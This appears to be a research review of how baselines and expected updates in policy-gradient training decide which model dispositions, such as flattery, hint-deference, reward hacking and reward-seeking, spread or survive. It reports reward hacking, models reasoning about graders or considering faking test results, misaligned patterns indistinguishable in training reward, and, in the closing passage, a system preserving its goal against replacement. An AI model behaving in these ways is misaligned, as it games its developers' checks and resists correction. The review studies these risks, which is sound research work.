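Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RL Perceptron*, built a model of policy learning that they could solve exactly. A perceptron is the simplest neural network, and it outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In each episode, a student perceptron makes T decisions about random inputs, and a teacher perceptron defines the right answers. The student earns a reward only if all T decisions are right, and may receive a penalty otherwise.

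When the inputs have a very large number of dimensions, the randomness averages out and a few equations describe the whole run. If the length of the student's weight vector is fixed, we only need to track one number, the overlap ρ between the student's weights and the teacher's. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they point in the same direction.

Patel and colleagues fixed the reward at 1 and increased the penalty, with 13 decisions per episode. The only stable overlap was high for small penalties and low for large ones. For penalties in between, both a high and a low overlap were stable, and a student with random starting weights almost always ended at the low one. This in-between range was much smaller with 8 decisions per episode. Students simulated with the exact REINFORCE update also failed to learn if the penalty was too large.

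A larger penalty changes the scale of the rewards as well as the baseline, but their equation also allows a comparison that changes only the baseline. For rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline b and weights of unit length in the model's scaling, it becomes

dρ/dt = α P^(T−1) (1 − ρ²) / √(2π) − α² ρ E[(r − b)²] / (2T),

where P is the probability that a single decision is right. The first term is the average pull towards the teacher and does not contain b. The second is a drag caused by noise, because random steps in a space with many dimensions nearly always lead away from any particular direction. The baseline affects only this drag, through the average squared advantage.

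Solving the equation for T = 13 and α = 1 gives the following results for a student that starts with no overlap.

| Baseline | Stable overlaps | Final overlap | Episodes with all 13 decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.97 | 0.01 | About 1 in 7,500 |
| Value baseline | 0.97 | 0.97 | 36% |

At the start, nearly every episode fails. With b = 0 a failure causes no update, but with b = 0.5 it causes a sizeable random step, and these steps overwhelm the updates from the rare successes. A student would need a starting overlap above about 0.73 to reach the better solution with b = 0.5. If the step size is below about 0.2, the poor solution disappears and a random start is enough to reach the better one. This fits the variance-only view, on which smaller steps can make up for a noisy baseline, but it shows that the extra noise can change where training settles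 at a fixed step size.

The model's update simplifies REINFORCE, and a baseline would change the average length of the student's weights if their length were not fixed. A more important limitation is that one of the two stable solutions earns far more than the other, so they are not equally rewarded. Patel and colleagues also trained agents on two video games, Bossfight and Pong, but they varied how strict the condition for a reward was, not the baseline.

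### Simpler solutions and the geometry of regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, have a theory that does cover ties. It extends singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises these probabilities after each episode. The learner favours regions of parameter space with a low value of

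n G + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes, G is the regret and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A low λ means that a relatively large volume of nearby parameter settings performs almost as well.

While n is small, the learner can favour a simple policy over a complex one with lower regret. As n grows, the regret term dominates and the learner switches to the lower-regret policy. If two policies have the same regret, the learner continues to favour the simpler one. The odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the difference in λ, so after 10,000 episodes a difference of 1 gives odds of about 10,000 to 1.

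To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained deep networks to move a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top left corner. Training typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. This matches the predicted trade-off between regret and complexity, but the policies in the three stages earned different rewards.

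In the last stage of every run, the estimate of λ gradually fell even though the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training moving to a simpler representation of the same behaviour. If they are right, training chooses among equally rewarded parameter settings, although here the choice makes no visible difference to what the mouse does.

Every run used REINFORCE without a baseline, so the experiment cannot show whether a baseline affects the choice among equally rewarded policies. The theory in effect uses the best possible return from each episode's starting position as a baseline, which makes the noise vanish at every optimal policy on a grid with no random events. Without that baseline, sampling noise could continue in the training runs after the mouse had learned the shortest routes. If that noise caused the late fall in complexity, an accurate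 value baseline should slow or stop the fall. Other causes are possible, because the policies were only approximately optimal and some average gradient remained. Elliott and colleagues also say that the relation between their idealized learner and SGD is an open problem.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that vary only the baseline and compare equally rewarded policies. The closest is the four-room gridworld experiment by Chung and colleagues, but its goals had different values, so the agents were choosing between better and worse policies.

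It would become a test of ties if it had two goals of equal value at equal distances from the start. The useful measurement would be how unevenly each run's final policy splits its probability between the goals, since by symmetry about half the runs should end at each goal whatever the baseline. The two-arm calculations suggest that natural policy gradient with a low baseline would produce policies that go almost always to one goal. With an accurate value baseline, the policy should keep whatever mixture it had when it stopped making mistakes. With the ordinary gradient and small steps, a baseline above the tied return should have the same effect as one equally far below it.

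The mouse and cheese grid would also work, because there are usually many equally short routes when the cheese is both above and to the left of the mouse. Training the same network with and without a value baseline would show whether the runs settle on different routes, and the estimates of λ could reveal differences between networks that take the same routes.

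## Predicting which dispositions spread from the expected update

Equally rewarded dispositions are a special case. Usually, one disposition is more common than another in responses that earn reward, and training then spreads it even if nobody meant to reward it. The strongest argument for ignoring baselines is that a disposition spreads because it is correlated with reward, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change that correlation.

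### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for training, with responses in place of animals. Each response a has a trait score z(a), which might be 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over the policy's responses. An update from policy π to policy π′ multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, w(a) = π′(a)/π(a). Under the old policy these weights average 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. So

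T′ − T = Σ π′(a) z(a) − Σ π(a) z(a)

= E[w z] − E[z]

= E[w z] − E[w] E[z] = Cov(w, z).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with the trait tend to have higher weights than responses without it. In the table's example, an update multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Kind of response | Before | Weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
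| Flattering and right | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Flattering and wrong | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Plain and right | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Plain and wrong | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Flattery rises from 30% to 32%, although the update treated flattering and plain answers alike, because 40% of the right answers were flattering and only 20% of the wrong ones were. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

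The full equation has a second term, E[w Δz], for cases where the update changes the trait score of a given response. This term is zero for traits visible in the response, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the network, such as how strongly a response activates some internal feature, because training can change how the network represents that feature.

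The equation contains no reward, step size or baseline. It holds for any two policies, even if the second is a random scramble of the first, as long as the second makes no response possible that was impossible under the first. This limits what the equation can show about baselines. Its weights come from the policy change that actually happened, so they already include any effect the baseline had, and the equation holds whether the baseline helped the run or ruined it.

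### From an identity to a forecast

A forecast has to obtain the weights from the rewards before the update takes place. This is easiest for natural policy gradient on one prompt, with a separate softmax parameter for every response. Averaged over samples, the algorithm adds α (r(a) − b) to the parameter of response a. If training applied this average step exactly, the weights would be

w(a) = exp(α (r(a) − b)) / E[exp(α (r − b))] = exp(α r(a)) / E[exp(α r)].

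The factor exp(−αb) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For a small step, w(a) is about 1 + α (r(a) − J), where J is the expected reward, which gives

T′ − T ≈ α Cov(r, z).

The change in the trait equals the step size times the covariance of reward and trait, whatever the baseline. In the flattery example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05. The weights in the table correspond to a step size of about 0.41, so the predicted rise is about 0.02, which matches the table.

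With rewards of 1 and 0, each update in this idealized training multiplies the probability of every right answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. The share of right answers that are flattering therefore stays at its initial 40%, and as the wrong answers disappear, the share of all answers that are flattering approaches 40% too.

If each of many prompts has its own parameters, the baseline can differ between prompts and still cancel within each one. The trait level then changes by α times the average within-prompt covariance, so correlation between prompts has no effect. Suppose a model always flatters on easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and never on hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Flattery and reward are strongly correlated over all its responses. But every response to a given question has the same trait score, so the expected update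 doesn't change how much the model flatters.

To stop a trait from spreading, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λz from the reward. The covariance then becomes Cov(r, z) − λ Var(z), where Var is the variance, so flattery initially falls if λ is above 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. The penalty works because it depends on the response, which a baseline by definition cannot do, so on this argument no baseline could have the same effect.

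### The ordinary gradient favours common responses

The covariance formula is exact for small natural-gradient steps, but most training does not use natural policy gradient. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the average step moves each parameter by α π(a) (r(a) − J), and the trait changes by approximately

α Σ π(a)² (r(a) − J) (z(a) − T).

The baseline is absent here too, but the extra factor of π(a) gives common responses more influence, which can reverse the direction of change. Suppose the plain right answers in the flattery example all use a single wording with a probability of 30%, and the other responses are 70 wordings with a probability of 1% each. Flattery is still positively correlated with reward, so natural policy gradient would still spread it. But the ordinary gradient would reduce it at first, by about 0.013α per update, because the common plain answer gains so much.

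A neural network is not so sensitive to wording, because it shares parameters across responses, and raising the probability of one flattering answer tends to raise that of others. For any network, a small expected update changes the trait by approximately

α ∇J · ∇T,

the step size times the inner product of two gradients. The trait rises if the direction that increases the reward also increases the trait. Neither gradient depends on the baseline. But predicting the product requires knowing how the network generalizes from one response to another, which a correlation between reward and trait does not reveal.

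*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which examines how reasoning models collapse into a few strategies, derives a similar equation for the probability of each response. The equation includes a measure of how strongly training on one response affects another, and separate noise terms for the choice of prompts and for the batch. The argument that baselines don't matter depends on leaving out such noise.

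### Head starts and hidden motives

Geodesic uses the same softmax policy to study how much a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning matter. One of its toy models has three cognitive patterns. The first usually fails the task. The second is aligned and usually succeeds. The third is misaligned. It succeeds as often as the second in training but behaves differently in new situations. Each pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the second and third patterns have the same effective reward.

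In Geodesic's calculations with the exact gradient, the successful pattern with the higher starting probability became dominant. Runs with different starting mixtures of aligned and misaligned patterns had identical success rates throughout training, so a developer watching only the reward curve could not have distinguished them, but they behaved differently on new tasks.

Lattimore's equation for tied arms describes this rich-get-richer effect, which depends on the algorithm. In the earlier example of two tied arms that start at 30% and 20%, the exact ordinary gradient takes the first arm towards 100%. Natural policy gradient, also applied as an exact average, keeps the two arms in a ratio of three to two, so they end at 60% and 40%. If the first arm stands for the aligned pattern and the second for the misaligned one, the algorithm determines whether any misalignment survives, whatever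 the baseline.

Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and can always earn the reward by hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading. If the two approaches start out equally likely, the exact gradient leads to hacking. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve tasks faithfully, and hacking takes over only with much more training.

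Hacking can take many updates to spread. Suppose the model has stopped failing for any other reason and hacks 0.1% of the time. With a step size of 1, the exact ordinary gradient needs about 2,500 updates to raise hacking to 50%, or about 25,000 if hacking starts at 0.01%. Natural policy gradient, which does not slow down for rare actions, needs only about 35 updates from 0.1%. The baseline doesn't affect these times, because they are all calculated from average updates. On this account, a developer who wants to keep hacking rare would do better to lower its starting probability or stop training early.

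Geodesic also ran simulations with finite samples. Runs from the same starting point still spread out, but less with larger batches and smaller steps. All of them used the leave-one-out baseline, so they don't compare baselines.

### Hitchhiking in a table of responses

Soubki and colleagues first tested the Price equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 prompt-action pairs, and started with all actions equally likely. Each pair had a hidden quality, drawn at random, that determined the action's chance of earning a reward. Some pairs also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Training lasted 2,000 GRPO updates, each using 64 prompts and eight sampled actions per prompt.

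The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative, with the same reward function in every case. The covariance formula predicts this from a uniform start, where π(a) is the same for every action and the ordinary gradient points in the same direction as the natural gradient. The experiment could have contradicted this prediction. The Price equation also reproduced the trait's path exactly, but that match was guaranteed because, with a fixed trait score and exact probabilities, E[w z] is the new trait level.

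Estimating the equation's covariance from samples introduces error. With at least 64 sampled pairs per update, the estimated total change in the trait by the end of training was within about 0.005 of the true change. With fewer pairs, the error was as large as 0.024.

### Learning to follow hints

For the language model test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on the arithmetic questions. In five conditions, the questions came with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth condition had no hints. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 18 runs in all, and rewarded only correct answers.

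To measure deference separately from bad arithmetic, they asked each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint named another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

The measure was near zero at the end of training when hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints. At 50% accuracy, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three at each of 75% and 90%. The models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present, so they could do the arithmetic.

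A simple calculation with expected updates accounts for the pattern across conditions. Suppose the model defers with probability d, the hint is right with probability h, and the model's own calculations are right with probability c. Its expected reward is then

J = d h + (1 − d) c.

If one shared parameter sets the log-odds of deferring, the gradient of J with respect to it is d (1 − d) (h − c), so deference spreads as long as the hints' accuracy, h, is higher than that of the model's own arithmetic, c. Guessing among the four options is right 25% of the time, so hints that are right 10% or 25% of the time are never better than guessing. More accurate hints have an advantage early on, but even hints that are right 90% of the time are less accurate than the arithmetic the model could eventually learn. Deference can therefore last only if it takes over while c is still low, because a model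 that always defers gets no practice at calculating.

This explanation depends on the shared parameter. If the model could set its behaviour separately for each question, the gradient would teach it to defer where the hint was right and to work out the answer where the hint was wrong. The model can't tell these questions apart without doing the arithmetic, so what it learns from good hints carries over to bad ones. The calculation does not explain why runs in the same condition ended so differently. The seeds changed both the training questions and the sampled responses, and a small early difference could decide the outcome near the point where the two strategies are equally good.

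Across the conditions, the average change estimated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.016. Each estimate used the probabilities the policy gave to the same responses before and after an update. It didn't require the rewards or advantages, so it would have been just as valid with a different baseline, but it could be computed only after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the policy and the traits evolve.

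### Features inside the network

Their experiment with internal traits came closer to forecasting. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate parts that are easier to interpret. Before training, they chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated and five with almost no correlation. They measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, to keep the trait scores fixed.

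Features that were positively correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. Neutral features mostly stayed close to their starting activity. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change without reference to the baseline. It predicted the size of the change less well. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that.

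The forecast may have been imprecise partly because they calculated the correlations after pooling eight responses to each of 150 questions. A feature that was active mainly on easy questions would then have correlated with reward, but training need not change such a feature, as in the example of the model that flatters only on easy questions. Calculating the correlations within each question and averaging them would test the forecast more fairly. The Price equation estimates used the updated policy, so they were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured changes.

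### Motivations that work in many environments

*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. In its toy model, the policy attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by relying on local skill, meaning habits that work in that particular environment. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking, S its success rate and L the success rate of the local skill. The expected reward is p S + (1 − p) L, the same formula as for hints. Training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to p (1 − p) (S − L), and the log-odds of local success in proportion to (1 − p) L (1 − L).

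In a single environment, local skill usually catches up with a rare motivation before that motivation spreads. With p = 1%, S = 0.6 and L = 0.2, reward-seeking is three times as successful as local skill. But the model hardly ever tries reward-seeking, so the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by only about 0.004 per unit of training time, compared with about 0.16 for local success. Local skill catches up before the probability of reward-seeking reaches 1.1%.

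More environments change the result if the motivation carries over between them and local skills do not. Every environment then strengthens the same tendency to seek reward, while each local skill improves only through practice in its own environment. If S is held at 0.6 and the motivation carries over completely, 50 environments raise reward-seeking to a peak of about 10% before local skill catches up, and 60 raise it to more than 99.9%. If the starting probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the switch happens at around 540 environments instead of 55. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relation in a more detailed version of the model, where the boundary is almost a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

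Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the framework in words and uses it to sort possible interventions. A highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of rival motivations. Developers could therefore change which motivations a model starts with, or arrange for a different motivation to produce the same rewarded behaviour. Inoculation methods attempt the second by supplying a harmless reason for a behaviour, such as an instruction that permits it, so that training doesn't strengthen the harmful motivation. In the Price equation, this means trying to reduce the covariance between the reward and the harmful trait without changing the reward. Puria warns that the method might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to particular features of the environment.

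The toy model follows the gradient of expected reward without sampled updates, so subtracting a different number from the reward in each environment would not change any of its rates. It has more serious simplifications, several of which *Physics of RL* acknowledges. In the model, each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, the effects of different environments add up, and local skills do not improve the reward-seeking strategy. In reality, a model that reasons about its grader still needs to be able to write the code or do the arithmetic.

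In the toy model, varied training favours reward-seeking even if the total number of updates is fixed. Adding environments leaves less practice for each local skill, while a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all of the training. This reasoning depends only on the average update, so confirming it in real models would not settle whether baselines matter. Varied training should also favour other skills that work across many environments, such as careful reading of instructions and basic arithmetic. Reward-seeking gains on a more benign strategy only if it earns more reward, carries over better between environments or starts out more common.

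Apollo Research and its co-authors have since proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in a paper led by Teun van der Weij. The framework quantifies the pressures that training exerts on a trait, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about dispositions that have so far been mostly qualitative. They tested it empirically across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

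### Motivations that fit the selection process

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the reward-seeking hypothesis to other motivations. The argument is that reward-seeking is a natural result of training because it is a simple goal and leads to high reward without unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that wanted something unrelated to its training would have to work out that earning reward now would help it get that thing later, whereas a reward-seeker can skip this step. Both properties also apply to a wider family of motivations, which Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking. These motivations aim at whatever causes a model's behaviour to be selected, and the recorded reward is only one candidate.

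The argument is verbal. It compares motivations by how well training rewards the behaviour they lead to, regardless of luck in any particular run, so it fits most naturally with expected updates. The covariance formula supports its main claim, because a motivation that reliably leads to high reward in every environment has a positive covariance with reward wherever the model still makes mistakes.

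The expected update is much less useful for predicting which fitness-seeking motivation will spread. A motivation to get a high score and a motivation to have one's behaviour reinforced earn the same expected reward if they produce the same responses in training. An exact natural-gradient update would then preserve the ratio between them. In Geodesic's softmax model, the exact ordinary gradient would favour whichever was more common at the start.

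## Whether a baseline can decide which disposition survives

Because a real run samples only some of the possible responses, most of its updates can weaken a disposition even if the expected update strengthens it. The baseline affects how often this happens. Whether it also affects which disposition the model ends up with depends on how much randomness from sampling remains in large-scale training.

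### Two dispositions as two arms

Suppose a coding model usually patches whatever the error message points to, and occasionally looks for the cause of the bug. Treat the two dispositions as the arms of a softmax bandit. The common one has a probability of 0.98 and a reward of 0.7, and the rare one has a probability of 0.02 and a reward of 1. (The arithmetic would be the same if the rare disposition were cheating on the tests.)

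Drawing the common disposition changes the log-odds of the rare one by −0.04α(0.7 − b), and drawing the rare one changes them by 1.96α(1 − b). Weighting these changes by 0.98 and 0.02 gives an average of

0.0392α [(1 − b) − (0.7 − b)] = 0.01176α.

The average update raises the rare disposition's log-odds by the same amount at every baseline, but the individual updates differ. The table shows the change in log-odds in units of α.

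| Baseline | After the common disposition (98 draws in 100) | After the rare one (2 in 100) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | 1.96 | 0.01176 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.01176 |
| 0.706 (value baseline) | 0.0002 | 0.576 | 0.01176 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.01176 |

With no baseline, the typical update favours the common disposition, and the rare one depends on large gains from two draws in a hundred. Setting b = 1 makes the typical update favour the rare disposition instead.

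Part of this difference is ordinary variance. Variance is lowest at a baseline of 0.994, where a draw of either disposition changes the log-odds by exactly 0.01176α, so a baseline of 1 is almost free of noise. Baselines of 0 and 1.988 are equally noisy but push in opposite directions. At 1.988, each draw of the common disposition moves the log-odds 0.052α towards the rare one, and each draw of the rare disposition moves them 1.94α towards the common one.

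The example also makes high baselines look better than they are, because the rare disposition is the only alternative. If we add a useless disposition with a reward of 0 and the same probability of 0.02, then with b = 1 each draw of the common disposition raises the probability of the good alternative and the useless one equally. A high baseline can keep rare dispositions available, but training still needs samples of them to separate the good from the bad.

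When responses are sampled in groups of eight, only about 15% of groups contain the rare disposition. In the other 85%, all eight responses show the same disposition and a group-mean baseline makes their advantages add up to zero, so the log-odds don't change, even if some responses pass and others fail. If one response shows the rare disposition, the group mean is 0.7375 and that response has an advantage of 0.2625. So with a group mean, the two-arm policy stays where it is until the rare disposition is sampled, whereas with no baseline it moves further from the rare disposition in the meantime.

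### Losing a rare disposition early

A baseline could decide which disposition survives if it made a rare one disappear before the policy had sampled it often enough. With single samples, a step size of 1 and no baseline, about 9% of runs don't draw the rare disposition in their first 1,000 draws. In those runs, its probability has by then fallen from 2% to about 0.07%. With b = 0.7, its probability stays at 2% until it is first drawn, and the chance of 1,000 draws without it is about two in a billion. With natural policy gradient, the same step size and no baseline, 96% of runs never draw the rare disposition.

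Smaller steps or larger batches remove most of this effect. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary gradient's figure falls from 9% to about 0.007%. A batch of 768 responses, the size Khatri and colleagues used, would contain about 15 examples of the rare disposition, and the chance that it would contain none is about two in ten million.

Shared parameters also help, because the same trait can appear in responses to many prompts. If each prompt had its own parameters, training would have to find the careful approach to debugging separately on every task. If one parameter controls it everywhere, 1,000 prompts with eight responses each supply about 149 groups that contain the rare disposition, and all of them train the same tendency. The drawback is that updates on groups without the rare disposition can also change how often it appears, by changing features it depends on.

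A long run can also recover from a bad start. Under the exact ordinary gradient with a step size of 1, the rare disposition takes about 95 updates to climb from 2% to 50%, and about 2,400 to reach 50% from 0.07%. An early loss of this kind is temporary in theory, but it would last throughout a 100-update run.

These replies are weaker for much rarer dispositions. If a disposition has a probability of one in 100,000, then 100 batches of 768 responses would miss it in about 46% of runs. In those runs, its reward never enters an update, whatever the baseline. A high baseline would raise its probability slightly, along with that of everything else the policy hadn't tried.

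### Dispositions that earn the same reward

If two dispositions earn the same average reward, sampling noise can lead training to favor one over the other, as in the random walk between tied arms. No baseline removes this noise completely if the reward varies. For example, if both dispositions solve 70% of tasks and the grader awards 1 or 0, the variance of the noise is proportional to 0.70 with no baseline and 0.21 with a baseline of 0.7.

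Large batches shrink the remaining random drift. With single samples, the log-odds of two equally likely dispositions would typically shift by 1 in about 100 updates. With batches of 768, the same shift would take about 77,000 updates at the same step size. In a run of ordinary length, small systematic effects would probably matter more than this random walk. For example, the two dispositions might earn slightly different rewards on a few tasks, or updates aimed at other skills might strengthen one of them.

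The objective can also cause policies to concentrate on a few outcomes, even without noise. In tasks with many solutions of comparable quality, trained policies routinely collapse onto a small subset. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this collapse from maximizing expected return, whereas researchers usually attribute it to weak exploration or weak regularization. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds a related problem with penalties for leaving the starting model. When verifiable rewards are equal and the penalty is weak, the target policy itself tends to concentrate its probability.

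In the two-disposition example, such a penalty can determine which disposition ends up more common. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, dispositions that start at 98% and 2% stay there if they earn the same reward. If the rare one earns 1 and the common one 0.7, the rare one's final share is 29% with a penalty strength of 0.1 and 89% with a strength of 0.05.

Reasoning text is a plausible place to look for ties in practice, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward however the steps are worded. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the strange, seemingly nonsensical language that reasoning models sometimes develop. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. Koller proves that RLVR's optimization pressure permits unlimited drift in language, while supervised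 fine-tuning does not, and finds in experiments that drift arises when the task is new to the base model.

A proof that the reward permits language drift doesn't show whether noise, shared parameters or a real advantage causes it. Koller's last result suggests a real advantage in at least some cases, because it proves that drift can't be constrained without constraining expected reward. If ordinary wording always did equally well, a developer could enforce it without reducing expected reward. Language drift therefore isn't a clear case of noise determining which of several equally rewarded wordings survives, and the results don't show that the baseline causes it.

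### Learning from an older model's responses

The baseline has its most direct influence in off-policy training, where it changes the average update unless the training is fully corrected. Suppose 1% of the responses in a fixed data set show the rare disposition, and training uses no importance ratios. The baseline then determines each disposition's final share, by Arnal and colleagues' theorem.

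| Baseline | Final share of the rare disposition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.69 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 100% |

Here the baseline decides which disposition survives, and chance plays no part. But an engineer couldn't safely use the baseline to control which one survives, because the result changes abruptly when the baseline is just below 0.703, the average reward in the data, and Arnal and colleagues' Llama runs collapsed when they set the baseline at the average.

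Fresher samples make the effect much smaller. Suppose the samples come from an older copy of the model in which the rare disposition had a probability of 1%, compared with 2% now. The average update to the disposition's log-odds is −0.0081α at b = 0 and 0.0119α at b = 1, so the choice of baseline determines the update's direction. If the older copy's probability was 1.98%, the average updates are 0.0114α and 0.0118α. Training on slightly outdated samples should behave almost like on-policy training in this respect, unless a small error in the same direction accumulates over many updates.

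### The argument from what training reinforces

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning need not come to pursue reward itself, as some AI safety researchers had expected. An agent gets reward after doing something, and the update makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets reward for putting away trash while it is attending to the trash, training strengthens the habits of recognizing and collecting trash, but not thoughts about the reward button, because the robot has none.

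Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Convergence theorems require the agent to try every action often enough, so they don't guarantee that training will eventually produce such an agent. An agent that tried every action available in the world would soon destroy itself. People can know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and still never try it, so their learning never reinforces taking it.

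He also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce something that wants reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that care only about fitness. And if a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he corrected the essay, withdrawing this as a general claim about policy gradients. A baseline gives a simple counterexample: with b = 1, the common disposition earns a reward of 0.7 but becomes less likely each time it is sampled.

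The argument about exploration still holds after this correction, and it doesn't depend on a particular baseline. Under the exact ordinary gradient, a rare disposition's log-odds grow at a rate proportional to its probability. If the disposition started at one in a billion, with the same rewards as before, it would need about 1.7 billion updates at a step size of 1 to reach 50%. The average update already accounts for how seldom the policy samples the disposition. Turner's reasoning therefore supports the claim that starting probabilities matter, but gives no separate reason to think baselines do.

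Critics doubt that thoughts about reward stay so rare. A system that can invent new strategies needs a curious exploration policy, which would make it more likely to stumble on unintended ways of getting reward. A language model also begins reinforcement learning with much knowledge about how developers train and test models. Turner said in the essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. He also conceded that a broad curriculum might favour thoughts about reward over task-specific skills, as *Physics of RL* later argued.

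*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal this. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. A disposition with a probability of 5% would appear in about a third of groups of eight, which would give reinforcement learning many chances to strengthen or weaken reward-related reasoning.

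This undermines a premise of the 2022 argument as applied to present-day language models, but not its conclusion about pure reward optimizers. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* takes an intermediate position. The commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thinks the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning makes sufficiently capable models at least partly fitness-seeking.

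Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, and some of the disagreement comes from treating all reward hacking as evidence of reward-seeking. A boat in a racing game that keeps circling to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model that considers faking its test results, and refrains because a grader might notice, is seeking reward without hacking. Its outputs can be identical to those of a model that never considered cheating.

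### A baseline that does change the final policy

A year after the essay, Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, blamed the value baseline more directly. In their example, a language model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each time the estimated value falls after a "party", the next "wedding" earns a positive advantage again, so training can reinforce "wedding" without limit. They also argued that the value baseline discourages exploration by penalizing any action that does worse than the policy's current average.

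Their alternative subtracts the predicted return of the chosen action instead of the average return from that state. Once the prediction for "wedding" is accurate, choosing "wedding" again causes no update. Starting from even odds, the policy settles at about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party", because each word's reward adds a fixed amount to its starting score.

Because this quantity depends on the action, it changes the objective. It also favors whichever disposition is already common. In the two-disposition example, the better one would rise from 2% to only 2.7% and stop there. We would want that if the rare disposition were cheating, but not if it were careful debugging.

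Turner and Einhorn tested the method with a tiny transformer that played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperation and defection. With the method, the model kept a mixed strategy, but results varied between trials and the policies seemed to drift slowly, perhaps towards choosing at random. The method prevented collapse, but it is unclear what it converges to.

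Commenters objected that the ordinary value baseline was not responsible. One attributed the oscillating value estimates to a fixed learning rate and the premature collapse to poor exploration. The arithmetic of the two dispositions supports them on the narrower point. With an exact value baseline of 0.706, the typical draw moves the policy very slightly towards the untried better option, whereas with no baseline it moves the policy away from it. An always-"wedding" policy also has the highest expected reward.

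### How far the outcome depends on the path

Researchers also disagree about how much the course of training affects the final model. Højmark and colleagues regard reward-seeking as a natural attractor, because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. If that is right, different training runs should produce increasingly similar dispositions as training is scaled up. Turner expects a system to settle earlier on a goal that was correlated with reward in the past, such as putting away trash. A system that understood its own training could then avoid actions that would cause this early goal to be replaced, so the goal would persist.

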